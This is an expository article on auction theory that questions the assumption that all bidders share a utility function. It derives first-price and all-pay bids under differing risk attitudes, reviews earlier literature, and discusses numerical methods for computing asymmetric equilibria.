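# Bidders with Different Utility Functions: Why Auction Theory's Symmetry Assumption Is Hard to Justify

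## What auction theory assumes about bidders

Auction theory is the branch of economics that studies how people bid under a given set of rules, who wins the item and how much the seller earns. In its standard model, bidders are interchangeable. They may value the item differently, but each was equally likely to value it at any given amount, each gets the same satisfaction from a given sum of money, and each knows that this is true of the others. In *Equilibrium Analysis in Markets with Asymmetric Utility Functions*, Bichler, Ewert and Ockenfels (2025) write that such assumptions are "hard to justify from observations in the field or in the lab". They object mainly to the assumption that all bidders share a utility function, which is a rule for converting monetary gains into satisfaction. Judging this objection requires separating the shared utility function from several other assumptions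 that are usually stated with it.

### Auction formats and private valuations

In a first-price auction, each bidder submits one sealed bid, and the highest bidder wins and pays their bid. Governments allocate mining leases this way, and firms buy goods and services through a reversed version in which the lowest price wins. In a second-price auction, bids are also sealed and the highest bidder wins, but the winner pays only the second-highest bid. This format is rarer, although *Improvements to auction theory and inventions of new auction formats* (2020), the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' background paper to that year's Nobel prize in economics, lists collectibles and search advertising among its uses. In an all-pay auction, the highest bidder wins, but every bidder pays their own bid. Economists use it mostly to model contests in which all the rivals spend money or effort and only one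 gets the prize.

Two familiar open formats reduce to the sealed ones. In a Dutch auction, the price falls until somebody claims the item, so a bidder only has to decide at what price to claim it, which is the same as choosing a bid in a first-price auction. In an English auction, the price rises until one bidder is left. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to them stays in up to that amount, and the winner pays roughly what the last rival was willing to pay, as in a second-price auction.

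A bidder's valuation, written v, is the most they would pay for the item. The usual model of valuations comes from William Vickrey's 1961 paper *Counterspeculation, Auctions, and Competitive Sealed Tenders*, which compares an auction to a parlor game. Each player draws a card from a deck whose composition everybody knows, looks at it privately and bids. The highest bidder wins the difference between the card's value and the bid. Economists now call this the independent private values model. "Private" means that a bidder would not change their valuation if they learned a rival's, and "independent" means that one bidder's valuation carries no information about another's. Valuations of an oil lease are not private in this sense, because a company that saw a competitor's seismic results would change its own estimate.

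The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences calls this setting useful for analysis but rare in practice. Milgrom and Weber (1982), in *A Theory of Auctions and Competitive Bidding*, think it most nearly fits non-durable consumer goods, which people buy to use rather than resell. It is easy to produce in a laboratory, where the experimenter can assign the valuations.

### Four kinds of sameness

Part of the basic assumption in Riley and Samuelson's *Optimal Auctions* (1981) is that bidders' valuations are independent and come from one common distribution. Two bidders may still have very different valuations, say 30 and 90, but before the valuations are drawn, each bidder is equally likely to have the higher one.

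Bidders have symmetric utility if the same function converts profit into utility for all of them, so a gain of 20 gives each the same utility whatever card they drew. Vickrey assumed this function was a straight line, which makes bidders risk-neutral, meaning that they maximise expected profit, the average money gain. He explained that this let him ignore any aversion to risk or taste for it.

Auction theory also assumes that the distribution of valuations and the bidders' utility functions are common knowledge, meaning that every bidder knows them, knows that the rivals know them, and so on. For the distribution, economists call this the common prior, which *The Price of Anarchy in Auctions* (Roughgarden, Syrgkanis and Tardos, 2016) describes as the players' common beliefs about everyone's valuations. For utility, the assumption often goes unstated because there seems to be nothing to know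 when bidders are risk-neutral. The theory still needs it, because a bidder who could not tell whether the rivals were cautious or reckless could not predict their bids, and so could not work out a best reply.

Finally, bidders can be the same in their behaviour. A bid function is a rule that gives a bid for every valuation a bidder might have. A Bayesian Nash equilibrium is a set of bid functions, one per bidder, in which no bidder can raise their expected utility by changing only their own function. The equilibrium is symmetric if all bidders use the same function.

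Even when bidders are identical, the prediction that they use the same bid function does not follow automatically. Suppose two bidders in a second-price auction have valuations between 0 and 100. In one equilibrium, the first always bids 100 and the second always bids zero, since the second could win only by paying 100. Riley and Samuelson therefore list a common, strictly increasing bid function as a separate property of the auctions they study. Roughgarden and colleagues report that the equilibrium is unique in a first-price auction with risk-neutral bidders whose valuations come from the same distribution, so identical bidders in that auction do use the same bid function.

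Cox, Smith and Walker (1985), in *Experimental Development of Sealed-Bid Auction Theory; Calibrating Controls for Risk Aversion*, point out that if all bidders have the same risk-averse utility function, they should all use the same bid function, which experimenters can check against actual bids. Drawing every valuation from one announced distribution rules out differences in how bidders' valuations are distributed. If people with the same valuation still bid differently, they differ in utility or in what they believe about each other, or they are not playing the equilibrium, but the difference in bids is not enough to tell which.

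### Risk attitude and the first-price bid

A first-price bidder who bids their full valuation makes no profit even when they win. Every reduction in the bid adds to the profit from winning and takes away some of the chance of winning. How a bidder weighs the two depends on their attitude to risk, and the literature on auctions mostly describes that attitude with constant relative risk aversion, or CRRA. In this form the utility of winning at a price b is

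(v − b)^η

and the utility of losing is zero. The risk exponent η equals 1 for a risk-neutral bidder, lies below 1 for a risk-averse one and above 1 for a risk-seeking one. For a bidder with η = 0.5, a fifty-fifty chance of gaining 40 is worth as much as 10 for certain, because half the square root of 40 is the square root of 10. A risk-neutral bidder would hold out for 20.

"Constant relative" means that bids scale with the stakes, so if all the sums at stake triple, a CRRA bidder triples the bid. (The textbook coefficient of relative risk aversion is 1 − η.) Utility depends only on the profit from this one auction, not on the bidder's other wealth. Cox and colleagues defend that choice by citing many studies in which people's risk-taking varied little with their starting wealth.

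The equilibrium for two bidders takes only a few lines. Both have the exponent η, and their valuations are independent and uniform between 0 and 100, so that every number in the range is equally likely. Suppose the rival bids some fixed fraction k of their valuation. A bid of b then wins whenever the rival's valuation is below b/k, which has probability b/(100k). The chance of winning is proportional to the bid, and expected utility is

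(v − b)^η × b/(100k).

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative with respect to b to zero gives

1/b = η/(v − b),

so v − b = ηb, and

b = v/(1 + η).

The second derivative of the logarithm is negative, so this is a maximum. The rival's fraction k has dropped out of the solution. If the rival bids the fraction 1/(1 + η) of their valuation, the best reply is to do the same, so the two bid functions form an equilibrium. The winning probability stops rising once b passes the rival's highest possible bid, 100k, but when both bidders use the same fraction, neither wants to bid above that. Bichler and colleagues derive the formula from a differential equation instead, so they don't have to guess that bids are proportional to valuations.

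A risk-neutral bidder with a valuation of 80 therefore bids 40. If both bidders have η = 0.5, a bidder with the same valuation bids 80/1.5, or about 53.3. The bidder adds the extra 13.3 to reduce the risk of losing. In the symmetric equilibrium, though, the rival also bids more, so the price rises but the bidder with the higher valuation still wins. A bidder with a valuation of 80 wins 80 per cent of the time in either case, and expected profit falls from 32 to about 21.3.

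With N bidders a bid has to beat N − 1 rivals, the winning probability is proportional to b raised to the power N − 1, and the same steps give

b = (N − 1)v/(N − 1 + η).

Vickrey derived the risk-neutral version, (N − 1)v/N, in 1961. EconPort's *Bayesian Nash Equilibrium in First-Price Auctions*, part of an online handbook of experimental economics, traces the extension to CRRA bidders to papers from 1982. Bichler and colleagues write that they could find no earlier reference for their two-bidder formula, but it is the N = 2 case of the CRRA formula.

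For a valuation of 80 the bids are as follows.

| Number of bidders | Bid with η = 1 | Bid with η = 0.5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40.0 | 53.3 | 13.3 |
| 3 | 53.3 | 64.0 | 10.7 |
| 5 | 64.0 | 71.1 | 7.1 |
| 10 | 72.0 | 75.8 | 3.8 |

The column for η = 1 is the risk-neutral benchmark, and overbidding in a first-price auction means bidding above it. Risk attitude matters most when there are few bidders, because with many bidders competition pushes everyone's bid towards their valuation. Two bidders with η = 0.5 bid exactly as three risk-neutral bidders would. Someone who sees only the bids, and is unsure how many rivals the bidders thought they had, therefore cannot tell whether the bids are high because of risk aversion or competition.

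### All-pay and second-price bids

In an all-pay auction the payment is certain and only the prize is in doubt. Take two risk-neutral bidders with valuations uniform between 0 and 100, and suppose the rival uses an increasing bid function β. A bidder with valuation v who bids as though it were z wins with probability z/100 and pays β(z) regardless, for an expected profit of vz/100 − β(z). In equilibrium the best choice of z must be v itself. Setting the derivative to zero there gives β′(v) = v/100, and with a bid of zero at a valuation of zero,

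b = v²/200.

A bidder with a valuation of 20 should bid 2, one with a valuation of 80 should bid 32, and one with a valuation of 100 should bid 50. Bidders who are unlikely to win therefore bid very little. Risk aversion is harder to add here than in the first-price case because losers make a negative profit, and a fractional power of a negative number is not defined. Anyone who applies CRRA to this format needs an extra convention for losses.

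Finding the best bid in a second-price auction takes no calculus. Suppose a bidder with a valuation of 80 considers bidding 70. If the highest rival bid is 60, they win and pay 60 whether they bid 70 or 80, and if it is 90, they lose either way. The two bids lead to different results only when the highest rival bid falls between them. If it is 75, for example, bidding 70 forgoes a profit of 5. Bidding 90 can also do worse than bidding 80, because if the highest rival bid is 85, the bidder wins and pays 5 more than their valuation. Bidding 80 is at least as good as any other bid, whatever the rivals do.

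That comparison holds case by case, without any use of probabilities, so a bidder's attitude to risk does not change the best bid. A cautious bidder and a reckless one should both bid 80, provided they prefer more money to less and care about nothing else in the auction. Milgrom and Weber note that the result does not depend on symmetry either. It does require bidders to know their own valuations. A collector who is unsure whether a painting is genuine is taking a gamble even at a fixed price, so a risk-averse collector will bid less than a risk-neutral one with the same information.

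### Revenue equivalence

The risk-neutral bidder with a valuation of 80 pays 32 on average in all three formats. In the first-price auction, this bidder pays 40 with probability 0.8, and 0.8 × 40 = 32. In the all-pay auction, the bidder pays 32 for certain. In the second-price auction, the bidder wins with probability 0.8, when the rival's valuation is below 80, and then pays that valuation, which averages 40.

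Under the revenue equivalence theorem, every auction format brings the seller the same expected revenue if bidders are risk-neutral, their valuations are independent draws from the same distribution, the bidder with the highest valuation always wins, and a bidder with the lowest possible valuation expects to pay nothing. That revenue equals the average second-highest valuation, which is 33.3 for two bidders whose valuations are uniformly distributed between 0 and 100. Vickrey proved the theorem for uniform valuations. Twenty years later, Riley and Samuelson extended it, as did Roger Myerson independently.

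Milgrom and Weber's explanation of the theorem also shows why it needs risk neutrality. For a bidder, choosing a bid means choosing a probability of winning and an expected payment. A risk-neutral bidder cares only about those two numbers. A risk-averse bidder also cares how the payment is spread across winning and losing, so paying 32 for certain is different from paying 40 only on winning. If both bidders have η = 0.5, expected revenue rises from 33.3 to 44.4 in the first-price auction but does not change in the second-price auction.

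Maskin and Riley (2000), in *Asymmetric Auctions*, name four main assumptions behind the revenue equivalence theorem: risk neutrality, independent information, no collusion and symmetric beliefs. The list omits symmetric utility because risk neutrality for every bidder already implies it. They also find the theorem hard to reconcile with how auctions are used. If the format made no difference to revenue, there would be little reason to sell art almost always in open auctions and to award construction jobs by sealed tender.

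### Why theorists made bidders alike

Auction theorists first assumed symmetry for convenience. Vickrey introduced shared beliefs about valuations to make the problem tractable and "for simplicity", and he warned that once bidders stop being homogeneous, "the mathematics of a complete treatment become intractable". If all bidders use the same bid function, the theorist has only one unknown to solve for. Two kinds of bidder require two functions, each the best reply to the other, and Roughgarden and colleagues observe that the resulting equations mostly have no closed-form solution. Symmetry also shortens proofs. Riley and Samuelson, for example, obtain the seller's revenue by multiplying one bidder's expected payment by the number of bidders.

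A symmetric first-price model also predicts a single bid for each valuation, which an experimenter can compare with the data. The model's allocation is efficient, meaning that the item goes to the bidder who values it most, because when everyone uses the same increasing bidding function, the bidder with the highest valuation bids the most. If two bidders use different functions, for whatever reason, the highest bidder may not be the one who values the item most.

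None of this is evidence that bidders are alike. Vickrey guessed that the Dutch auction, and therefore the first-price auction, would come close to the efficient result only where bidders were "fairly homogeneous and sophisticated".

### Unequal valuations are a different problem from unequal utilities

Early on, theorists relaxed the assumption that all bidders' valuations come from the same distribution. In 1961, Vickrey solved a case in which one bidder's valuation is public and the other's is drawn uniformly between 0 and 100. In a first-price auction, the bidder with the public valuation has to randomise, because the rival would narrowly outbid any predictable amount. Vickrey found that this format earns the seller more than an ascending auction if the public valuation is above about 43, and less if it is below.

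Roughgarden and colleagues present an example with two bidders whose private valuations are uniformly distributed, one from 0 to 100 and the other from 0 to 200. In the first-price equilibrium, the weaker bidder, whose range is narrower, faces stiffer competition and bids more aggressively. The weaker bidder bids 66.7 when valuing the item at 100, but the stronger bidder bids only about 56.8 when valuing it at 150, and so loses it to someone who values it less.

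Maskin and Riley developed a general theory of such cases, with strong and weak bidders. They showed that strong bidders prefer the open auction, weak bidders prefer the first-price auction, and either auction can earn the seller more. In one of their examples, the weak bidder's valuation is uniform between 0 and 1 and the strong bidder's is uniform between 2 and 3. In the first-price auction, the strong bidder bids 1 to be sure of winning. In the open auction, they pay only the weak bidder's valuation, which averages one half. In another example, the strong bidder's valuation is always 2 and the weak bidder's is 0 or 2 with equal probability. The open auction then earns 1 on average and the first-price auction earns at most one half, because the strong bidder is tempted to bid low in the hope that the weak bidder's valuation is 0.

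Throughout this work, the strong and weak bidders both get utility v − b from winning and differ only in what each expects of the other. If both hold a valuation of 80 and face the same outside rival, whose bids are uniform between 0 and 60, they both bid 40. If one bidder's utility is instead (v − b)^0.5, that bidder bids 53.3 against the same rival. Unequal valuation distributions change bids through beliefs about the competition, while unequal utility functions change bids directly and then again as rivals adjust.

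Bidders can also know more about each other's valuations than about each other's utility functions. A company's costs, budget or market share may be public, and Bichler and colleagues accept that a common and symmetric prior is reasonable in industries where production is fairly standardised and competitors can estimate each other's costs. There is no comparable evidence of a rival's risk exponent, so the assumption that bidders know it is harder to defend than the assumption that they know roughly what the contract is worth to each other.

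According to Bichler and colleagues, researchers studied unequal valuations extensively but continued to assume that bidders share a utility function. Among the exceptions, Cox and colleagues argued in 1985 that describing bidders who differ in both taste and risk attitude takes at least two numbers per bidder, a valuation and a risk exponent. Their model already allowed the exponent to vary between bidders.

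## How equilibrium changes when risk attitudes differ

A bidder's best bid depends on what the rival is likely to bid, and so on what the bidder knows about the rival's attitude to risk. A long-time competitor may have a reputation for being cautious or bold, while a stranger at a one-off sale could be either. Theorists have modelled auctions where bidders know their rivals' risk attitudes and auctions where they don't, and the same person with the same valuation can bid differently in each.

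### When exponents are private

Cox and colleagues assume that each bidder's risk exponent is a random draw from a population of exponents between 0 and 1. Every bidder knows the distribution of exponents in the population but sees only their own exponent and valuation.

With two bidders and valuations uniform between 0 and 100, the equilibrium is surprisingly simple over most of its range. Suppose that a rival with exponent η bids v/(1 + η), the formula for bidders who all share that exponent. This rival bids less than b if their valuation is below (1 + η)b, which has probability (1 + η)b/100. The bidder doesn't know the rival's η, so the relevant probability is the average over the population,

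(1 + m)b/100,

where m is the mean exponent. The chance of winning is still proportional to the bid. The constant in front of b drops out when the bidder looks for the best bid, as the rival's fraction k did in the symmetric case, and the best reply is again v/(1 + η), with the bidder's own exponent. A bidder with η = 0.5 and a valuation of 60 bids 40 whether the population is mostly cautious or mostly risk-neutral.

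Each bidder's bid is therefore a linear function of their value, v. With N bidders, a bidder with exponent η bids (N − 1)v/(N − 1 + η), so the exponent can be calculated from the slope. Cox and colleagues point out that, over a series of experimental auctions, each subject's bids should fall on a straight line whose slope differs between subjects.

The lines hold only up to the highest bid that a risk-neutral bidder would make, which is 50 with two bidders and 75 with four. With two bidders, a bid of 50 beats every risk-neutral rival, even one with a valuation of 100. Bidding more helps only against more cautious rivals, so the chance of winning grows more slowly than the bid, and bidders with high valuations bid below the lines. According to Cox and colleagues, the solution in this upper range has no closed form.

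A population with only two exponents is simple enough to solve by hand, though. Suppose that half of all bidders have η = 1 and half have η = 0.5, and let ψ(b) be the valuation at which a cautious bidder bids b. A bid above 50 beats all the risk-neutral rivals and a fraction ψ/100 of the cautious ones, so it wins with probability (100 + ψ)/200. The condition for a best bid becomes

ψ′ = 0.5(100 + ψ)/(ψ − b),

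starting from a bid of 50 at a valuation of 75. The solution has a cautious bidder bidding 54.9 at a valuation of 90, where the straight line would give 60, and 58.9 at a valuation of 100, where it would give 66.7.

Van Boening, Rassenti and Smith (1998), in *Numerical Computation of Equilibrium Bid Functions in a First-Price Auction*, computed the curved part of the bid functions for four bidders. They drew exponents from a beta distribution, which is flexible and has a bounded range, and let the range extend above 1 to include risk-seeking bidders. They then varied the range's upper limit, the mean exponent and the share of risk-seekers to see how the shape of the bid functions changed. Risk-seekers shorten the straight part, because it ends at the highest bid that the most risk-seeking type would make. With four bidders, it ends at 60 instead of 75 if exponents go up to 2.

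Strictly speaking, this model is still symmetric. A bidder's private information is now a pair of numbers, a valuation and an exponent, and all bidders draw their pairs from the same distribution. In equilibrium they all follow one rule that assigns a bid to every pair, so two subjects whose bids fall on different lines are following the same rule with different exponents. Each bidder expects the same spread of bids from any rival. The model stays so tractable because it lets utility functions differ but keeps bidders interchangeable before the draws. It suits strangers in a laboratory better than two firms that have studied each other for years.

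### When bidders know each other's exponents

Now suppose that bidder 1 has the exponent η₁, bidder 2 has η₂, and both know this. They need separate bid functions, and it is easier to work with the inverses. Let φ₁(b) be the valuation at which bidder 1 bids b, and φ₂(b) the same for bidder 2. If bidder 1 bids b, they win when bidder 2's valuation is below φ₂(b), which has probability φ₂(b)/100. Bidder 1 therefore maximises

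(v − b)^η₁ × φ₂(b)/100.

Taking logarithms and setting the derivative to zero gives η₁/(v − b) = φ₂′(b)/φ₂(b). In equilibrium the bidder who finds b optimal is the one with valuation φ₁(b), so v can be replaced by φ₁. The same steps for bidder 2 complete the pair:

η₁/(φ₁ − b) = φ₂′/φ₂

η₂/(φ₂ − b) = φ₁′/φ₁

The left side is the proportional loss of utility from bidding slightly more, and the right side is the proportional gain in the chance of winning. That gain depends on the rival's bid function, so the two equations must be solved together.

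The straight lines φ₁ = (1 + η₁)b and φ₂ = (1 + η₂)b satisfy both equations, but bidders can't use their personal lines again because the lines give different maximum bids. If bidder 1 is risk-neutral and bidder 2 has η = 0.5, the maximums are 50 and 66.7. Bidder 2 would then sometimes bid 66.7 against someone who never bids more than 50, when a much lower bid would be just as sure to win.

Nor can bidder 2 follow the line up to 50 and stay there. Everyone with a valuation from 75 to 100 would then bid exactly 50, and bidder 1, by going slightly above 50, could beat this whole group at almost no extra cost. The only way out is for both bidders to reach the same top bid, b̄, at a valuation of 100:

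φ₁(b̄) = φ₂(b̄) = 100.

Both functions start at zero, close to the personal lines. To meet at the top, the risk-neutral bidder's function has to bend upwards and the cautious bidder's downwards. Fibich, Gavious and Solan (2012), in *The averaging principle*, describe the same structure for risk-neutral bidders whose valuations have different distributions. In both cases, the equations are coupled, and the functions have a known start at zero and a shared end point whose position is unknown.

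For uniform valuations and two bidders, the top bid can be found exactly. Write x = φ₁/b and y = φ₂/b for the ratios of valuation to bid. The two equations become

b·y′ = y(1 + η₁ − x)/(x − 1)

b·x′ = x(1 + η₂ − y)/(y − 1).

Dividing one by the other removes b and puts each ratio on its own side:

(1 + η₁ − x)/(x(x − 1)) dx = (1 + η₂ − y)/(y(y − 1)) dy.

Near a bid of zero the ratios are those of the straight lines, 1 + η₁ and 1 + η₂. At the top both equal 100/b̄. Integrating between these points gives

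ln(1 − b̄/100) = (h(η₁) − h(η₂))/(η₁ − η₂), where h(η) = η ln η − (1 + η) ln(1 + η).

With exponents of 1 and 0.5, the right-hand side is 3 ln(3/4), so b̄ = 100(1 − 27/64), or about 57.8. As the exponents converge to a common value η, the formula approaches 100/(1 + η), the top bid in the symmetric case. Bids at lower valuations require one further integration, done by computer. The table compares the results with the symmetric equilibria.

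| Valuation | η = 1 against η = 1 | η = 1 against η = 0.5 | η = 0.5 against η = 1 | η = 0.5 against η = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 13.3 | 13.3 |
| 60 | 30.0 | 31.1 | 38.1 | 40.0 |
| 80 | 40.0 | 43.1 | 48.7 | 53.3 |
| 100 | 50.0 | 57.8 | 57.8 | 66.7 |

Knowing the rival's exponent makes almost no difference to bids at low valuations but a large difference near the top. For low bids, the chance of winning is nearly proportional to the bid against either rival, and the constant of proportionality doesn't affect the best bid. At a valuation of 100, a risk-neutral bidder bids 57.8 instead of 50 on learning that the rival is cautious, and a cautious bidder lowers the bid from 66.7 on learning that the rival is risk-neutral. At every valuation between 0 and 100, the cautious bidder still bids more than a risk-neutral bidder would, so the item can go to the bidder who values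 it less.

With more than two bidders, the right-hand side of each equation becomes a sum over the rivals,

η_i/(φ_i − b) = Σ φ_j′/φ_j for all j ≠ i,

and the shortcut through the two ratios no longer works.

### Risk aversion rewritten as pessimism

The equations look less exotic after a small rearrangement. Let G(b) be the probability that a bid of b wins. A bidder with exponent η maximises (v − b)^η G(b). This quantity is positive for any sensible bid, and raising positive numbers to the power 1/η does not change which of them is largest. So the bid that maximises (v − b)^η G(b) also maximises

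(v − b) × G(b)^(1/η).

This is the expected profit of a risk-neutral bidder who replaces the chance of winning with a power of it. For η = 0.5 the power is 2, so a bidder with a 60 per cent chance of winning acts as though it were 36 per cent. G² is also the chance of beating two independent rivals who each bid like the actual one, so the bidder acts as if there were two rivals instead of one. This is why, in the symmetric case, two such bidders bid like three risk-neutral ones.

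Cox and colleagues used the rearrangement to describe a rival theory in which bidders do not mind risk but underestimate their chances of winning, as if raising the true probability to a power that varies from person to person. This theory gives exactly the same bid functions, and they concluded that no auction experiment up to then could separate the two. Haruvy, Heinrich and Walker make the same point for current research, noting that first-price bids alone cannot distinguish this kind of probability distortion from constant relative risk aversion. A bidder's η therefore summarizes how they bid, and it measures their dislike of risk only if other evidence rules out misjudged odds.

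With two bidders, the rearrangement also turns unequal exponents into a problem that auction theorists already knew. Suppose both bidders have uniform valuations, but one is risk-neutral and the other has η = 0.5. The cautious bidder acts like a risk-neutral bidder whose rival's valuation is the higher of two uniform draws. The bid functions are therefore the same as in an auction between that rival and a risk-neutral bidder with a uniform valuation. The cautious bidder corresponds to the one with the uniform valuation, whom Maskin and Riley call the weak bidder.

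The translated auction matches the original only in its bid functions. Its profits and revenue differ because high valuations are more common in it. The translation also fails for three bidders with three different exponents, because any two of them would need different distributions for the third.

### Were these equilibria unknown before 2025?

Cox and colleagues published an equilibrium for first-price auctions in 1985 in which bidders' utility functions have different exponents. It was complete except for the curved top of the bid function, which Van Boening and colleagues computed in 1998. Bichler and colleagues are therefore wrong about first-price auctions when they write in 2025 that "equilibria in auctions with asymmetric utility functions were unknown so far". One could argue that the problems are different, because the two earlier papers treat exponents as private, while the 2025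 paper assumes that bidders know them.

That defence does not apply to later work. Maréchal and Morand (2011), in *First-price sealed-bid auctions when bidders exhibit different attitudes toward risk*, determined the asymmetric equilibrium strategies and analysed how differences in risk aversion affect markups (the gap between a bidder's valuation and bid), expected revenue and efficiency. Gong, Liu and Peris (2021), in *A First-Price Sealed-Bid Asymmetric Auction*, went further for two bidders, one with CRRA utility and the other with any concave utility function (any form of risk aversion). They proved that optimal markups exist and are unique.

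In applied work, Aryal, Charankevich and colleagues (2021), in *Procurements with Bidder Asymmetry in Cost and Risk-Aversion*, studied auctions in which the lowest price wins and firms know each other's exponents and cost distributions. They solved for the equilibrium repeatedly as part of a statistical estimation, building on a 2012 paper by Sandra Campo.

Bichler and colleagues found no reference for the symmetric formula v/(1 + η), but it was in print by 1985 as a special case of Cox and colleagues' bid function. Martin Bichler had also used it before. *Computing Bayes Nash Equilibrium Strategies in Auction Games* (Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner, 2022) uses "the analytical solution" for risk-averse first-price bidders as the benchmark for a numerical method.

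The earlier works on unequal exponents cover only first-price auctions. In their 2025 paper, Bichler and colleagues also computed equilibria for all-pay auctions, with two and with three bidders. They examined expected profit too, whereas earlier authors had mostly studied markups, revenue and efficiency instead.

### Solving the equations by computer

The standard numerical method, backward shooting, dates from 1994. The analyst guesses the top bid b̄, sets both inverse functions to 100 there, and follows the equations downwards in small steps. If the curves do not reach zero together, the analyst adjusts the guess and starts again. Shooting upwards from zero is no easier, because φ′/φ is undefined at zero and many solutions pass through that point.

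Backward shooting is unstable at low bids. In the example with exponents of 1 and 0.5, a small error in the ratio of valuation to bid grows by a factor of about 5.5 each time the bid halves. After six halvings, from 57.8 to 0.9, the error has grown by a factor of more than 20,000. Aryal and colleagues cite a 2011 proof by Gadi Fibich and Nir Gavish that this instability is inherent in the method.

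Fibich and Gavish's alternative treats finding the equilibrium as a boundary-value problem. It starts with a rough guess at the whole curve, fixes both ends and improves all the points between them together, so errors don't build up from one end to the other. Aryal and colleagues extended this method to bidders who each have their own risk exponent. They needed accurate values everywhere because some of the real bids in their data lay close to the boundary. *Learning in repeated auctions* (2020), in its survey of asymmetric first-price auctions, mentions a different approach that approximates the unknown functions by polynomials and solves for the coefficients.

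The equations are sometimes easier to solve when bidders are risk-neutral. Kaplan and Zamir (2007), in *Asymmetric First-Price Auctions with Uniform Distributions*, found explicit solutions for two buyers whose valuations are uniform on any two ranges. When both exponents are 1, the sum of the two equations integrates directly to φ₁φ₂ = b(φ₁ + φ₂) plus a constant, but it no longer integrates if the exponents differ.

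### Learning an equilibrium on a grid

Bichler and colleagues used SODA (simultaneous online dual averaging), which Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner introduced in 2022, instead of differential equations. In SODA, simulated bidders adjust their bids to each other until none can gain much by changing their bids further.

First, the program replaces the continuous ranges of valuations and bids with grids. The 2022 paper mostly uses 64 points for each, and the 2025 paper 100. A bidder's strategy becomes a table with a row for every valuation and a column for every bid. Each entry is the probability that the bidder has that valuation and makes that bid, so each row must add up to the probability of its valuation. A bidder with a given valuation may randomize among several bids, and the bids don't have to follow a straight line or any other shape.

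Next, the program calculates each entry's expected utility against the rivals' current tables. Suppose a bidder has a valuation of 80 and a rival who currently bids half their valuation. Bids of 30, 40 and 50 win with probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1. A risk-neutral bidder's expected utilities are 30, 32 and 30, so 40 is the best of the three bids. With η = 0.5, they are about 4.2, 5.1 and 5.5, so the bidder prefers 50. Only this step uses the exponent, so giving each bidder a different one takes hardly any extra programming.

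All the bidders then update their tables at the same time. In the dual-averaging version, the program multiplies each entry by a factor that grows with its expected utility, then rescales the row. Bichler and colleagues used a variant called Frank-Wolfe, which finds the best bid in every row and moves some of the row's probability to it. The fraction moved in round t is 2/(1 + t), which is a fifth in round 9 and a fiftieth in round 99.

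After each round, the program checks for profitable deviations by comparing the expected utility of each bidder's current table with that of the best possible reply to the rivals' current tables. In the 2022 experiments, the program stopped when no bidder could improve by more than 0.01 per cent, or after 1,000 rounds. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner proved that, for single-item auctions, an approximate equilibrium on the grid is also an approximate equilibrium of the continuous auction, with an extra error that shrinks in proportion to the grid spacing.

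They tested the method on two first-price bidders who share an exponent η of 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9. On a scale from 0 to 100, the computed bids were typically within a point of v/(1 + η), and each run took less than a second. In the 2025 paper, a risk-neutral bidder faces a rival with η = 0.8 or 0.6, and some auctions include a third bidder. The bid functions are curved, as they must be for all bidders to have the same top bid.

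For losses in all-pay auctions, Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner raise the size of the loss to the power η and put a minus sign in front. With η = 0.5, losing 4 counts as −2 and losing 16 as −4. An even chance of losing 16 or nothing is then as bad as losing 4 for certain, although the average loss is 8. A bidder labelled risk-averse in the model is therefore risk-seeking about losses, and in an all-pay auction most bids by people with low valuations end in a loss. They find that such bidders bid less at low valuations, which agrees with an earlier theoretical analysis, but the exact bid curves depend on a treatment of losses that is hard to call risk aversion.

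### How far to trust a computed equilibrium

SODA is not guaranteed to converge. Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner show that the mathematical conditions that would guarantee convergence do not hold throughout the grid version of the auction, although the method converged in every auction they tried. If it converges to a single bid for each valuation, the result is an equilibrium of the grid version.

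There is a partial explanation for symmetric auctions. SODA is a no-regret algorithm, meaning that in the long run it does at least as well as the best fixed strategy in hindsight. When all bidders use such algorithms, their average play approaches a coarse correlated equilibrium, which is a joint pattern of bidding, possibly coordinated, in which no bidder would gain by switching to a fixed strategy. An auction can have many of these equilibria, and most need not resemble the Bayesian Nash equilibrium. But if there is only one, it is the Bayesian Nash equilibrium, so average play must approach it.

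Ahunbay and Bichler (2024), in *On the Uniqueness of Bayesian Coarse Correlated Equilibria*, proved that symmetric all-pay auctions have only one such equilibrium, as long as bidders use the same smooth, increasing strategy. For first-price auctions, the proof also requires either that every bidder's strategy be strictly increasing throughout or that low valuations be more common than high ones (a strictly concave cumulative distribution). The proof does not cover the uniform distribution, a borderline case, though their numerical experiments suggest that the result extends to it. Without such conditions, bidders with different valuations can pool at the same low bid.

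These proofs compare every bidder's behaviour with a single common bid function, so they do not apply to bidders with different exponents, who have no such function. Bichler and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on the check for profitable deviations instead. That check is a sound measure of lost utility, but bids can lose little utility and still differ noticeably from the equilibrium bids. In one of the 2022 tests, a second-price auction in which nobody knew the item's true value, Frank-Wolfe's bids lost almost no utility compared with the exact equilibrium but were off by about 0.2 on a scale that ran to 1.5. The errors were at low valuations, where bids rarely win and mistakes have little effect on utility. Passing the check also does not rule out a second equilibrium, although Gong and colleagues have proved that the equilibrium is unique for two bidders in a first-price auction.

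A case with a known answer roughly indicates the remaining error in the 2025 calculations. Two risk-neutral bidders with uniform valuations should each earn an expected profit of 16.67 in both the first-price and the all-pay auction. The computed profits are 16.75 and 16.51, respectively, so differences of about a tenth of a point are too small to interpret.

Newer methods have widened the range of auctions that can be solved, but mostly not to auctions where bidders' risk attitudes differ. *Efficient Equilibrium Computation in Symmetric First-Price Auctions* (Filos-Ratsikas, Giannakopoulos and colleagues, 2026) gives the first algorithms with a guaranteed reasonable running time for the symmetric case, in which bidders' valuations are independent draws from the same continuous distribution. *Equilibrium Computation in First-Price Auctions with Correlated Priors* (2025), by the same four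 researchers, allows one bidder's valuation to carry information about another's. It proves that with discrete valuations and bids, even deciding whether an equilibrium without randomised bids exists is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm can do it quickly in every case. It also gives fast approximation algorithms for a fixed number of bidders.

Heymann and Mertikopoulos (2026), in *An empirical study of Fictitious Play for estimating Nash equilibria*, applied fictitious play, a method from 1951, to the same kind of correlated auction. Each simulated bidder repeatedly makes the best reply to the average of the rivals' past bids. The method needs no differential equations and no symmetry, so replacing v − b by (v − b)^η for each bidder would be straightforward, although they did not test this. On 20 randomly generated auctions, the method ended close to equilibrium every time. It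 worked best when nobody received the item after a tie, a rule that Bichler, Fichtl and Oberlechner had also adopted because it improved their results. Heymann and Mertikopoulos do not claim that the method converges in all first-price auctions, and fictitious play is known to cycle forever in some games.

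## Laboratory evidence that bidders in the same auction behave differently

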